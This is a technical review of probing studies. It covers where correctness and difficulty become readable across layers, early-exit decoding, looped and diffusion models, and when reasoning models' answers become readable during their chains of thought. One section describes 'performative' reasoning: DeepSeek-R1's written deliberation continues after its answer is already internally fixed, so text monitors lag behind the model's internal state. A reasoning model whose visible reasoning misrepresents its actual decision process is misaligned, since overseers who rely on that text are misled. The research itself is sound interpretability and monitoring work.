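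In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's vectors contain information about the correctness of its answers that other models' vectors lack. For each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they trained one correctness probe on the model's own vectors and others on the vectors of other models reading the same questions. They tested the probes on questions where one model was right and the other wrong, so that a probe couldn't succeed by predicting the other model's result.

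On factual questions, the model's own vectors gave better predictions than other models' vectors starting at a relative depth of about 0.25 to 0.40, and their lead tended to grow in later layers. Averaged over layers, the lead on TriviaQA was a modest 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC. On maths problems, the model's own vectors had no consistent lead at any depth. On GSM1K, a newer set of problems like those in GSM8K, other models' vectors mostly worked better.

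These probes read activations at the end of the question, so the result doesn't cover signals that appear while a model works through a solution. Before the model starts its solution, a correctness probe on maths problems may mainly detect how hard the problem is for language models in general. If so, its best layer would be the one where difficulty is easiest to read.

### Where difficulty itself is readable

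Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, trained linear probes to predict problem difficulty at every layer of four models. They used about 4,000 problems from American mathematics competitions, with difficulty scores derived from human results, and had GPT-5.1 translate them from English into 20 other languages. They trained each probe on problems in one language, then tested it in the same language and in the others.

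| Model | Best layer, same language | Relative depth | Best layer, other languages | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1 of 32 | 0.94 | 15.7 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.6 of 28 | 0.81 | 9.1 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12.1 of 16 | 0.75 | 6.1 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.3 of 36 | 0.40 | 8.6 | 0.24 |

Averaged over languages, the best layer in every model was shallower when probes were tested on other languages than when they were tested on the language they were trained on. The researchers conclude that models first represent difficulty in a form shared between languages and later in a form specific to each. The depths differ between models, and the deeper of the two layers in Qwen3-8B has a lower relative depth than the shallower one in Llama-3.1-8B.

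The choice between the two layers hardly matters within a language, but a probe that has to work on new languages needs the shallower one. Within a language, the probes' rank correlation with human difficulty was about 0.8, and using the shallower layer lowered it by only 0.007 to 0.015, even in Llama-3.1-8B, where the two are about 14 layers apart. Using the deeper layer on other languages lowered the correlation by 0.055 to 0.192.

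The labels here measure how difficult the problems are for humans, not how often the model itself fails. An earlier study, *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), probed for both kinds of difficulty, using human results for competition problems and language models' results for GSM8K. Because each kind of label came from a different dataset, a difference in the best layer could be due to the label or the dataset.

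Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, predicted difficulty from a model's whole written solution. They recorded the vector at one layer for every token and found the directions along which these vectors varied most. The effective dimension is the smallest number of directions that together account for a set share of the variance, such as 95%:

effective dimension = smallest k for which (ν₁ + … + ν_k) / (sum of all ν) ≥ 0.95

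Here ν₁ is the variance along the strongest direction, ν₂ the variance along the next, and so on. If four directions account for 60%, 30%, 6% and 4% of the variance, the effective dimension is 3, because the first three add up to 96%.

The researchers used 43 problems from the easiest level of MATH and 43 from the hardest, with three solutions per problem from each of three Qwen2.5 models. In the 7B model, the average effective dimension was 155 for easy problems and 285 for hard ones. They used effective dimension, measured at about 50%, 75% and 89% of the network's depth, to tell hard problems from easy ones. Across the three depths, the AUROC was 0.90 to 0.91 in the 0.5B model, 0.93 to 0.94 in the 1.5B model and 0.96 in the 7B model.

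Reading a layer at half depth therefore lost almost nothing, which counts against the idea that signals related to difficulty appear only in deep layers. But this measure differs from a correctness probe in its label and its input. Solution length may also explain part of the result, since a longer text can vary in more directions. In the 7B model, 16% of solutions to hard problems reached the 1,200-token limit, compared with none of those to easy problems, though a large gap remained after excluding the cut-off solutions.

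Different kinds of task also become readable at different depths. In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens trained probes at every layer of four models to recognise which of 16 categories a prompt belonged to. Spatial navigation and logical reasoning became readable earlier than some other categories. The exact order is fragile, because there were only 215 prompts, about 13 per category. When Bouwens skipped the standard rescaling of the vectors, the new order had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the original, and a different rescaling gave 0.10. Bouwens therefore recommends comparing only early, middle and late layers.

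### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies plots a correctness probe's performance across all layers for easy and hard versions of the same task. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) comes close, using the easy and hard sets of ARC, a collection of multiple-choice science questions. It trained probes at the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B to classify proposed answers as right or wrong. On the hard set, a probe trained on the easy set was 75.6% accurate, and one trained on the hard set was 75.3% accurate. The same probe therefore works for both sets at that layer, but a deeper layer might still work better for the hard questions.

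The family stories that Curth and colleagues used would make a good test, because a program can generate any number of them. The experiment would have five steps:

1. Generate stories of each length with the same closing sentence. Add irrelevant sentences to the shorter ones so that all the prompts have about the same number of tokens.
2. Run each story several times with different names to estimate the model's failure rate. Keep stories with similar failure rates at every length, so that only the number of steps varies.
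3. Collect equal numbers of right and wrong answers at each length, and train a correctness probe at every layer on the last token before the answer.
4. Choose the best layer on validation stories and score it on separate test stories. Repeat the whole procedure on resampled stories to get error bars for the best layer as well as for its AUROC.
5. Record the prediction depth of the same answers, the output confidence, and the score of a classifier that sees only the text.

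The second step matters because longer stories usually have higher failure rates, and either length or failure rate could shift the best layer. A companion experiment would fix the number of steps per story and vary the failure rate. Wrong answers to short stories may be rare, but the supply of stories is unlimited. A model that solves 95% of them would make about 1,000 mistakes on 20,000 stories. With 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers in each test set, an AUROC near 0.7 would have a standard error of about 0.012.

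The most useful result would be the AUROC lost on hard stories by reading the layer that is best for easy ones:

loss = AUROC on hard stories at their own best layer − AUROC on hard stories at the easy stories' best layer

If the best layer moved from 18 to 24 but the loss were only 0.003, the shift would matter little in practice. A loss of 0.05 with narrow error bars would show that difficulty changes where correctness is readable. The fifth step would show whether the shift follows the layer at which answers settle, and whether the probe adds information beyond output confidence or the wording of the story.

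A second test could use tool calls, in which a model fills in the parameters of a request to another program. *Getting the Parameters Right* (Yu, Sun et al., 2026) introduced a benchmark of 1,022 such calls to cloud-networking software. A fixed rule sorts them into five difficulty levels by how deeply the parameters are nested, how many depend on one another, and how many values the model must find in earlier results. All the calls use the same output format.

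Yu and colleagues trained probes to predict, just before the model wrote each value, whether that value would be correct. The best layer was about two-thirds of the way through the network. Plotting probe performance by layer separately for each difficulty level would be a quick first check of whether the best layer changes with difficulty, although the levels combine several sources of difficulty and some may contain too few mistakes for precise curves.

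## Stopping at an intermediate layer: early exit and models that repeat layers

An early-exit system decodes a provisional prediction partway through the network and, if its confidence is high enough, outputs it without running the remaining layers. This saves computing time on easy tokens. It also tests whether a layer's confidence is reliable for each input, because the system acts on that confidence. In results so far, confidence at a middle layer helps identify the tokens that need more layers, but early layers often assign high confidence to wrong answers.

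### The exit rule

For each new token, the system does the following:

1. Run the model up to an exit layer ℓ and decode the vector there, using a lens or a small classifier trained for that layer.
2. Compute a confidence score, usually the probability of the top token.
3. If the score reaches a threshold λ, output the top token and stop. Otherwise, continue to the next exit layer.
4. If no exit layer passes the test, output the final layer's prediction.
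5. After an early stop, fill in the cached states of the skipped layers.

With p(ℓ) for the distribution decoded at layer ℓ:

exit layer = smallest ℓ for which max p(ℓ) ≥ λ, or L if there is none

The last step is necessary because attention at each layer uses vectors, called keys and values, that the same layer computed and stored for earlier tokens. A token that exits at layer 14 of 28 has no keys or values at layers 15 to 28 for later tokens to use. The usual fix is to multiply the vector from layer 14 by each skipped layer's key and value matrices, as if the layers in between had added nothing.

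*Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) credits Elbayad and colleagues (2020) with the first framework that varied the number of layers used for each generated token. Schuster and colleagues (2022) then developed the confidence test for exiting early in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*. They compared several confidence scores, lowered the threshold as the text got longer, and calibrated it on separate data.

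The test itself takes computation, because computing a probability requires multiplying by the whole unembedding matrix. Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, calculates that one test takes as much computation as 9.2 layers in a 24-layer model with 0.5 billion parameters, and 2.4 layers in a 28-layer model with 7 billion. Testing at every layer would therefore use up the computation that stopping early saves, so Kaplan's system tests at only one layer.

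### Confident errors at early layers

*Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) measured confident errors at early layers of BERT-large, an older 24-layer model, on a task with two possible answers. The first three layers mostly gave the right answer a probability near 0.5. At layer 4, about 12% of the examples had a probability above 0.7 on the wrong answer. An exit rule with a threshold of 0.7 would have stopped there and output those wrong answers.

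*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) reports the same overconfidence in four Llama models on eight classification tasks. When the models could exit at any layer, no threshold preserved accuracy, so the researchers allowed exits only from layer 16 of 32 onward. Two of the four models had received extra training to make their intermediate layers easier to decode, so a poor match between early layers and the unembedding probably doesn't fully explain the overconfidence. Wynn and colleagues chose the halfway cutoff empirically and say it may not suit other tasks.

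Their study also shows that the last layer is not always the most reliable. When the prompt contained examples with wrong labels, accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer and then fell as later layers followed the bad examples. Over a wide range of thresholds, stopping early gave better answers than running the whole model. If no layer was confident enough, their system answered the question without the examples.

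Image classifiers can show a different pattern. In *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models*, Mofakhami, Bayat and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer network with a classifier at every layer. Its calibration error rose with depth, so the early layers' probabilities were more reliable on average. One likely reason is that each classifier was trained on correct labels, whereas a lens is applied to intermediate language-model layers, which were not trained to produce answers.

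Such training doesn't prevent every early mistake. Mofakhami and colleagues show a plain photograph of a snake that the early layers of a second image model misclassified with high confidence. This model also has a classifier at each layer, and with a threshold of 0.75 it would have exited at layer 5 with the wrong label.

Their remedy bases the decision to exit on measured accuracy instead of raw confidence. For each layer, they record how often the network was right on validation images with a similar confidence, and they allow an exit only if that share reaches a target. For example, if predictions with 90% confidence at layer 5 had been right only 60% of the time, a system with an 80% target would continue to layer 6. This works as long as new inputs resemble the validation data.

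### Generating text from a middle layer

Kaplan tested what happens when a language model acts on middle-layer confidence for many tokens in a row. The readout is similar to a tuned lens. Kaplan scored the generated text by its perplexity under the unmodified model. A perplexity of 10 means the tokens were, on average, as surprising as a choice among ten equally likely ones.

When a 24-layer model produced every token from layer 12, perplexity was 178, compared with 1.70 for the full model. The text typically stayed coherent for about eight tokens. Each bad token became context for the next, and the layer-12 readout was least reliable on text that had already begun to lose coherence. Retraining the readout on this degraded text lowered perplexity to 16.0 but extended the coherent stretch by only about one token.

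Kaplan then compared two ways of halving the compute. Running all the layers on a fixed schedule, such as every second token, gave a perplexity of 14.4. Running them only when the layer-12 prediction was not confident gave 3.2. Confidence at a middle layer therefore carries information about which tokens need the later layers.

A given confidence score is more reliable on some kinds of text than on others. Kaplan used layer 14 of a 28-layer model and looked for the lowest confidence threshold at which 90% of the tokens that exited early were among the full model's most likely choices. The threshold was 0.30 for arithmetic word problems, 0.89 for explanations in English and 0.98 for explanations of the same topics in Chinese. At those thresholds, 96% of the arithmetic tokens could exit early, compared with 22% of the English tokens and 8% of the Chinese.

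The arithmetic figure is misleading because most tokens in a worked solution belong to predictable phrases. Kaplan gave three models 60 problems that each model solved correctly when using all its layers, then allowed the models to exit halfway through their layers.

| Model | Correct, threshold 0.7 | Tokens exiting early | Correct, threshold 0.85 | Tokens exiting early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10 of 60 | 55% | 11 of 60 | 46% |
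| Qwen2.5-7B | 12 of 60 | 69% | 34 of 60 | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28 of 60 | 78% | 40 of 60 | 74% |

At a threshold of 0.7, the 7B model solved only a fifth of the problems, even though 87% of its early tokens were acceptable, the highest share for any kind of text. Asked for the mileage of a car that travels 75 miles on 5 gallons, the system wrote "Miles: 1000". Perhaps five of the about 200 tokens in a solution carry the answer, so errors in those five hardly change the share of acceptable tokens. Some of the damage may also come from the repaired cache, since Kaplan reports that its errors build up over long responses when every token exits.

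Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, found even less room for early exit in recent models, although they gave the exit rule an unrealistic advantage by letting it compare each layer's output with the final one. With accuracy allowed to drop by up to five percentage points, Llama 2 7B could skip 4.7% of its layers on MMLU, and Llama 3 8B only 0.2%. However, they applied the unembedding directly to intermediate vectors. In Kaplan's 0.5B model, a direct readout at half depth gave an acceptable token at most 1.4% of the time, compared with 61% to 78% for a trained readout. The savings may therefore be small partly because of the readout, rather than because the models settle on a token late.

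### Why early confidence misleads

At layer 8 of 32, a probability of 0.9 means that the evidence decoded so far strongly favours one token. The probability doesn't reflect what the next 24 layers may add, such as a retrieved fact. If the early evidence favours a wrong answer, that answer can get a high probability because the contrary evidence is still missing.

The exit rule makes this worse by stopping at the first layer that passes. If each of 16 exit layers had an independent 2% chance of being confidently wrong about a token, the chance that at least one would trigger a wrong exit would be 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%. Neighbouring layers tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure would be lower, but it would still exceed the error rate of any single layer.

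A monitor that reads confidence through a lens at an early layer has the first problem but can avoid the second by always reading the same layer. It also doesn't change the text, so its mistakes don't compound. But it needs a threshold set for that layer and that kind of text. If it averages confidence over a whole response, it can also miss five wrong digits, as Kaplan's fidelity measure did.

Training a probe doesn't necessarily give better predictions than using the lens. Kaplan trained a linear classifier on the layer-12 vector to predict whether the early token would be acceptable. Its AUROC was 0.59 to 0.75, compared with 0.78 to 0.85 for the readout's confidence. However, the label was agreement with the full model, and a probe may still be better at predicting whether the full model's answer is right.

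### Models that repeat their layers

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times before it predicts a token. With F for the whole block:

h(t) = F(h(t−1)), for loops t = 1 to T

A position in a model that repeats layers is given by the layer within the repeated block and the loop number. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, combine these into a virtual layer number, which counts each application of a layer separately. Ouro-2.6B runs 48 layers four times, so it has 192 virtual layers, and a relative depth of 0.5 is the end of its second loop. Huginn repeats only four layers in the middle and can run them a variable number of times.

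Ouro's virtual layers are easier to read at the end of each loop, where the model was trained to predict the next token. Wang and Reid found that the logit lens's top token matched the model's actual output at 64% to 71% of positions at the ends of loops, but at only 1% to 7% in the middle of a loop. A plot over all 192 virtual layers would therefore show confidence appearing and disappearing four times, largely because training made the vector decodable at the ends of loops.

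Kirin compared the same layer on successive loops, so the layer's weights were the same each time. A probe at layer 8 picked the best of several finished answers 40% of the time on the first loop, 56% on the second and 63% on the third, compared with 28% for guessing. The third-loop result was about as good as that of probes on the model's last layers. At two deeper layers, a probe trained on the fourth loop worked about as well on the first loop as one trained on the first loop. The direction the probe reads therefore seems to stay much the same across loops while the signal along it gets stronger. A standard transformer supported the same kind of probe, so answer quality can be read without looping.

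Many looped models can also decide how many loops to run. A small component called an exit gate gives a probability e(t) of stopping after loop t if the model has not stopped before. The overall probability of stopping at loop t is then:

q(t) = e(t) × (1 − e(1)) × … × (1 − e(t−1))

The model stops once the sum of these probabilities passes a threshold. If the gate gives 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 on the first three loops, the overall probabilities are 0.10, 0.36 and 0.27, so a model with a threshold of 0.5 stops at the third loop. Gates can be hard to train, and *Closing the Loop* (2026) identifies their early collapse as a key source of instability.

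### Whether harder inputs take more loops

Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) give fairly strong evidence in *SanSi* that harder inputs take more loops. They trained Ouro-1.4B to choose among listed options after each of eight loops and tested it on about 10,000 questions. They measured difficulty by how many of three ordinary models answered a question correctly, so it reflects other models' failures rather than this model's own. The loop at which an answer settles is its prediction depth, counted in loops instead of layers.

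| Ordinary models that answer correctly | Average loop at which the answer settles | Average loops before the gate stops |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| 0 | 2.8 | 4.8 |

The trend stops at the hardest questions, where the model often keeps a wrong first answer. Gan and colleagues also trained the model on puzzles in which each person says that another lies or tells the truth. The gate stopped the model after an average of 3.6 loops for chains of one statement, 6.5 for eight and 7.7 for sixteen. As with the family stories, longer chains also make the prompts longer.

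*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) found a similar ordering in small models trained on arithmetic expressions. The models stayed uncertain for more loops on expressions with more operations, and trained gates made the models exit later on them. Wang and Reid illustrate this ordering with single prompts in Ouro-2.6B. For a prompt about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" was the top answer by the end of the first loop. For a riddle about the currency of a boot-shaped country, "Italy" became readable in the second loop. The answer to 47 + 38 settled only in the fourth.

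Gan and colleagues' model became more confident with more loops, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Between the first and last loops, average confidence rose from 0.77 to 0.87 on right answers and from 0.57 to 0.66 on wrong ones. The AUROC for separating right from wrong answers by confidence rose only from 0.760 to 0.795. Calibration was best at the third loop, after which confidence kept rising although accuracy had nearly levelled off. Averaging the probabilities from all eight loops cut the final calibration error from 0.093 to 0.044.

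Confidence did become a much better signal of missing information. Gan and colleagues removed the key sentence from some questions and measured how often an intact question received higher confidence than an incomplete one (the AUROC). The AUROC rose from 0.835 after one loop to 0.935 after eight. A monitor for unanswerable questions would therefore gain much more from the later loops than a monitor for wrong answers.

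The loop at which an answer settles also helps predict whether it is right. Of the answers that never changed after the first loop, 82% were right, compared with 36% of those that changed at the last loop. But average final confidence was also lower in the second group, at 0.44 compared with 0.89, so the output already provides much of this information.

The two studies differ on whether confidence is a good signal for stopping. In Gan and colleagues' tests, a confidence threshold did no better than running the same number of loops on every question, while Ouro's gate matched the accuracy of eight loops while averaging 4.5. Popescu and colleagues' arithmetic models reached 99% accuracy with about 1.5 loops by stopping on confidence, and models trained together with a gate did worse. The best arithmetic models ended up with almost no errors, so they had few confident mistakes to stop on. On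 the original Ouro models, neither method was consistently better across six standard benchmarks.

### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts from a row of masked tokens and fills them in over many passes, called denoising steps. Each pass runs through all the layers, so researchers can choose both the layer and the step to probe. In *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, Chiu and Liu (2026) trained linear probes on LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, each running for 128 steps, to predict whether the finished output would be correct. The table gives the approximate range of the two models' best AUROCs.

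| Task | First step | Late steps |
|---|---|---|
| Structured data in a required format (JSON) | 0.78–0.80 | gain of about 0.04 |
| Code (MBPP) | 0.75–0.76 | 0.84–0.87 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.67–0.71 | 0.78–0.82 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 0.61–0.67 | 0.71–0.75 |

On the code, maths and science tasks, the signal grew by 0.08 to 0.11 over the denoising steps. The score at the first step mostly reflects how hard the prompt is. A probe on the prompt in Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model, did about as well on most tasks. When Chiu and Liu generated several outputs for the same JSON prompt and chose among them using the probe after one step, the chosen outputs were no better than average.

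Part of the later gain probably arises because the probe is applied to a nearly complete answer by the last step, instead of a blank one. Ordinary models also become easier to probe once they have answered. Visible features such as length and formatting don't explain all of the gain, since the probe beat a classifier using only those features in seven of eight comparisons.

The best layer for predicting success depended on the model and, in Dream, on the task. In LLaDA, it was usually between layers 22 and 28 of 33. In Dream, it stayed between layers 15 and 25 of 29 on the code, maths and science tasks, but on JSON it was between layers 17 and 23 in the early steps and between layers 4 and 7 later. Despite this large shift, the probe's ability to predict success changed little on JSON, where it improved less than on any other task.

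## Reasoning models: uncertainty spread over layers and over written tokens

Looped and diffusion models get extra computation by running their layers again, while reasoning models get it by writing a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. A harder problem could therefore delay a readable uncertainty signal to a deeper layer or to a later point in the text, and most of the evidence suggests the delay is in the text.

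### Why writing adds computation

Within one pass, information only moves up through the layers. Attention at layer ℓ can read earlier positions, but only the vectors that layer ℓ−1 produced there. What the last layer computes at one token can reach layer 1 at the next token only through the word the model writes. Each written token starts a new pass through all the layers, so the longest possible chain of computations, each using the result of the one before, grows with the text. For L layers and n written tokens:

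longest chain = L × (n + 1)

Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, so an immediate answer can use at most 64 layers in sequence. After 7,000 written tokens, the limit is about 448,000.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested whether models could tell if a given digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence, a task that needs this extra computation. Without written reasoning, models did little better than guessing. The researchers trained a readout, similar to a tuned lens, to predict the model's final answer from each token of its chain of thought. Until the model had counted the last digit, the readout gave the eventual answer a probability of about 0.5. Right afterward, the probability was 0.94 in Qwen3-32B and 0.97 in a 7B model trained on such tasks.

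Locating an uncertainty signal in a reasoning model therefore means specifying both a layer and a position in the text. Even for the confidence that Gemma stores after a short answer, the newline and the colon gave different layers, and a chain of thought has thousands of positions.

### Predicting success before the first token

Lugoloobi and colleagues probed GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that can reason with low, medium or high effort, at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. At each effort level, they sampled five answers per problem and trained a linear probe to predict whether the most common answer would be right.

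Averaged over three maths benchmarks, the AUROC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high, while accuracy on MATH rose from 86.6% to 91.4% and 92.0%. This fits the idea that the more a model is going to write, the more its success depends on text it hasn't written yet. However, the decline was less regular on individual benchmarks. The average excludes AMC, a competition for secondary-school students.

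| Test set | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |
| Average of the three above | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| AMC | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and at high effort the model got 28 of them right. With two failures, the AUROC compares just 56 pairs of problems, and 0.375 means that the probe ordered 21 of them correctly. Without AIME, the average goes from 0.81 to 0.75 and 0.77. The fall on AMC is better evidence because it comes from 2,975 test problems. The probe did no worse on MATH.

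A small neural network used as a nonlinear probe averaged 0.76 at high effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the signal is still present but harder for a linear probe to read. The improvement over the linear probe also depends on AIME, where the network scored 0.858. The network scored 0.823 on MATH, slightly worse than the linear probe, and 0.610 on GSM8K, clearly worse.

The AMC problems come with difficulty scores based on students' results, so the researchers could predict both human difficulty and the model's own success rate from the same vectors. The rank correlation with human difficulty stayed at 0.83 to 0.84 at every effort level, while the correlation with the model's success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.50 and then 0.40 across those levels.

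The model's vectors may not have lost any information, though. A classifier given only the words of each problem also got worse at predicting the success rate, from 0.42 to 0.31 and 0.25, so the probe's advantage over it stayed between 0.15 and 0.19. Success seems to have become harder to predict from anything available before the reasoning. This may be partly because many success rates are probably tied at 100%, since the model's majority answer at high effort was right on 84% of the AMC problems and each problem had only five samples.

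The probes were still useful for choosing a model. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained one probe for each of five options, including GPT-OSS-20B at its three effort levels, and sent each problem to the option with the highest predicted success after a penalty for cost. On MATH, this method matched the accuracy of always using high effort and cost about 70% less.

### When the answer becomes readable in the text

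Once the reasoning starts, a researcher can check at each point whether the model's eventual answer is already readable. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, did this for DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and for GPT-OSS-120B. They used 5,280 MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. All have four options, and the target was the option the model finally chose, right or wrong. The researchers cut the chain of thought at many points and predicted the answer in three ways:

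- An attention probe read one layer's vectors for all the tokens so far.
- Forced answering closed the reasoning and made the model name an option immediately.
- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the partial reasoning and named the option the model seemed to have settled on, or replied "N/A" if there was no clear sign.

An attention probe learns which tokens to read as well as what to read from them. In its basic form, it has a vector q that scores each token i and a vector v for each option:

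weight(i) = exp(q · h(ℓ, i)) / Σ exp(q · h(ℓ, j)), summed over all tokens j so far

score of an option = Σ weight(i) × (v · h(ℓ, i))

On MMLU, the best attention probe for R1 predicted the final answer correctly 88.0% of the time, averaged over all positions in the text. A linear probe that read a single token was correct 31.9% of the time, barely better than chance. The answer therefore doesn't seem to be present in the same linear form at every token. Similarly, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* found that copying a late-layer vector from one chain-of-thought token into a direct-answer run recovered the answer only 17% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 28% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Single tokens can still give early hints, since Xu and colleagues' nonlinear readout detected some MMLU answers near the start of the reasoning.

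On MMLU, the easier benchmark, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the reasoning, but the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually.

Boppana and colleagues compared how fast each method's accuracy rose during the reasoning. If the probe's accuracy rises from 70% to 95% while the monitor's rises from 20% to 90%, the gains are 0.25 and 0.70, and the gap measure is the difference, 0.45. A value near zero means that the two improve at about the same rate, although one may be more accurate throughout.

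| Model | Questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is very clear for R1. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gap on GPQA-Diamond is still about half the gap on MMLU, so its text also lags behind its internal state on hard questions.

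Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model keeps deliberating in text after its answer is readable. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave one option more than 90% from the first step, but R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe's top answer was at first the one that would be right in Python 2. This changed when the text turned to the differences in Python 3.

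Part of the gap on MMLU arises because the monitor was instructed to reply "N/A" when in doubt and not to solve the question itself. An early readable answer may also be only a first guess that the model would abandon if it found a mistake. Xu and colleagues found that, on almost all their tasks, answers read from the first few tokens were less accurate than those the model gave without reasoning. They describe the early signal as a rough impression of the answer rather than the result of a hidden calculation.

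MMLU and GPQA-Diamond differ in more than difficulty, but models of different sizes can be compared on the same questions. Boppana and colleagues fitted attention probes to four smaller models trained on R1's outputs. Averaged over the text, probe accuracy on MMLU was 55% for the 1.5B model, 64% for 7B, 72% for 14B and 73% for 32B, against 88% for R1 itself. The 1.5B model's answer was barely readable at the start and became readable mainly in the second half of its reasoning. The answer to the same question therefore seems to become readable later in models for which the question is harder, although the models differ in other ways too.

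*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracked the probability of the final answer after each reasoning step and found that it often jumped in a single step, well before the reasoning ended. Later steps barely changed it.

### Where the text itself shows uncertainty

Uncertainty in the written reasoning is also concentrated in a small share of the tokens, so averaging over all of them dilutes it. Xu and colleagues scored chains of thought from Qwen3-32B by how improbable their tokens were. Using all the tokens, typically more than 7,000, gave an average AUROC of 0.72 for telling right answers from wrong ones. Using only the 100 least probable tokens raised it to 0.78.

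Phrases that signal doubt can also help a monitor identify uncertain responses, but not find the token where the model's answer changed. Boppana and colleagues used Gemini to mark steps in which R1 backtracked, reconsidered or expressed a sudden insight. Such steps were about half as common in responses where the probe stayed above 90% confidence throughout (0.020 per step, compared with 0.045 in the others). But they did not reliably occur near shifts in the probe's prediction. In R1's answers to MMLU questions, reconsiderations tended to follow a shift, while on GPQA-Diamond they did not.

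### Reading the final answer or the next word

An answer probe may succeed because the model is about to write the answer down. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using synthetic puzzles in which a model weighs several named candidates. They trained two probes at the token just before the first mention of a wrong candidate, before the right one had appeared. One probe predicted the candidate about to be named, and the other predicted the final answer.

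In Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time, and the second 22.1%, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. Near the conclusion, the final answer was unreadable 16 tokens before the model wrote it, but readable 86% of the time one token before. Researchers who probed only the token just before the answer could mistake the model's preparation to write a word for a decision.

The result on MMLU was the opposite. Han and colleagues applied attention probes to Qwen3-8B at positions where the next option letter differed from the final one. The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, and the probe for the next letter beat its baseline by 23. The final-answer probe was already 40 points above its baseline before any option letter appeared in the text. The early readability that Boppana and colleagues found on MMLU is therefore unlikely to come only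 from letters about to be written.

The puzzle and MMLU experiments used different probes and models and tested different positions. An attempt to separate the effects of these factors failed because some probes did not train properly. The results plausibly differ because a model can often recall the answer to an MMLU question but has to work out the answer to a puzzle.

On MMLU, whether the answer is readable early also depends on the probe. Han and colleagues used an attention probe that saw only the latest 64 tokens from a 7B model trained on R1's outputs. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, it predicted the final letter 29% of the time, about as often as a guesser who always names the most common letter would. Boppana and colleagues' probe on a 7B model could read everything written so far and did much better on average. If the answer is stored at a few tokens, a short window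 will often miss them.

### Whether the answer will be right

These probes predict which answer a model will give, not whether it is correct. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied correctness in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*. Reasoning models often reach an answer, reconsider it and try again, so the researchers split each chain of thought at words such as "wait" and "alternatively". They had another model mark each intermediate answer right or wrong, then trained a probe to predict that mark from the last layer's vector at the end of each part.

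For an 8B model trained on R1's outputs, the probe's AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K (calibration error 0.05), 0.84 on MATH (0.03) and 0.80 on AIME (0.10). A probe trained on MATH still ranked AIME answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.76, but its probabilities became badly wrong, with a calibration error of 0.28. One likely reason is that 77% of the intermediate answers were right on MATH and only 35% on AIME.

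Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict whether an intermediate answer would be right before the model reached it. Accuracy rose quickly over the first tenth of the text leading up to the answer, changed little through the middle, and rose again in the last tenth. It was about 65%, 69% and 74% at the 10%, 50% and 95% points, and peaked at 79%. Always predicting "right" would score about 77%, so these accuracies are unimpressive, but they show that the signal grows unevenly along the text.

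David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, gave Qwen3-8B 750 easy problems from MATH (levels 1 and 2) and 750 hard ones (levels 4 and 5). The model solved 85% of the easy problems and 32% of the hard ones. A linear probe on its last layer predicted success from the first few tokens of its reasoning.

| Reasoning tokens written | AUROC, easy problems | AUROC, hard problems |
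|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 32 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

On both groups combined, the AUROC after four tokens was 0.84, higher than in either group alone, because the probe could also score well by telling easy problems from hard ones. The probe predicted success somewhat better within the easy group than within the hard group, and this difference grew over the next 28 tokens. This fits a slower build-up on hard problems, but each test set had only about 150 problems per group, so the difference could be due to chance.

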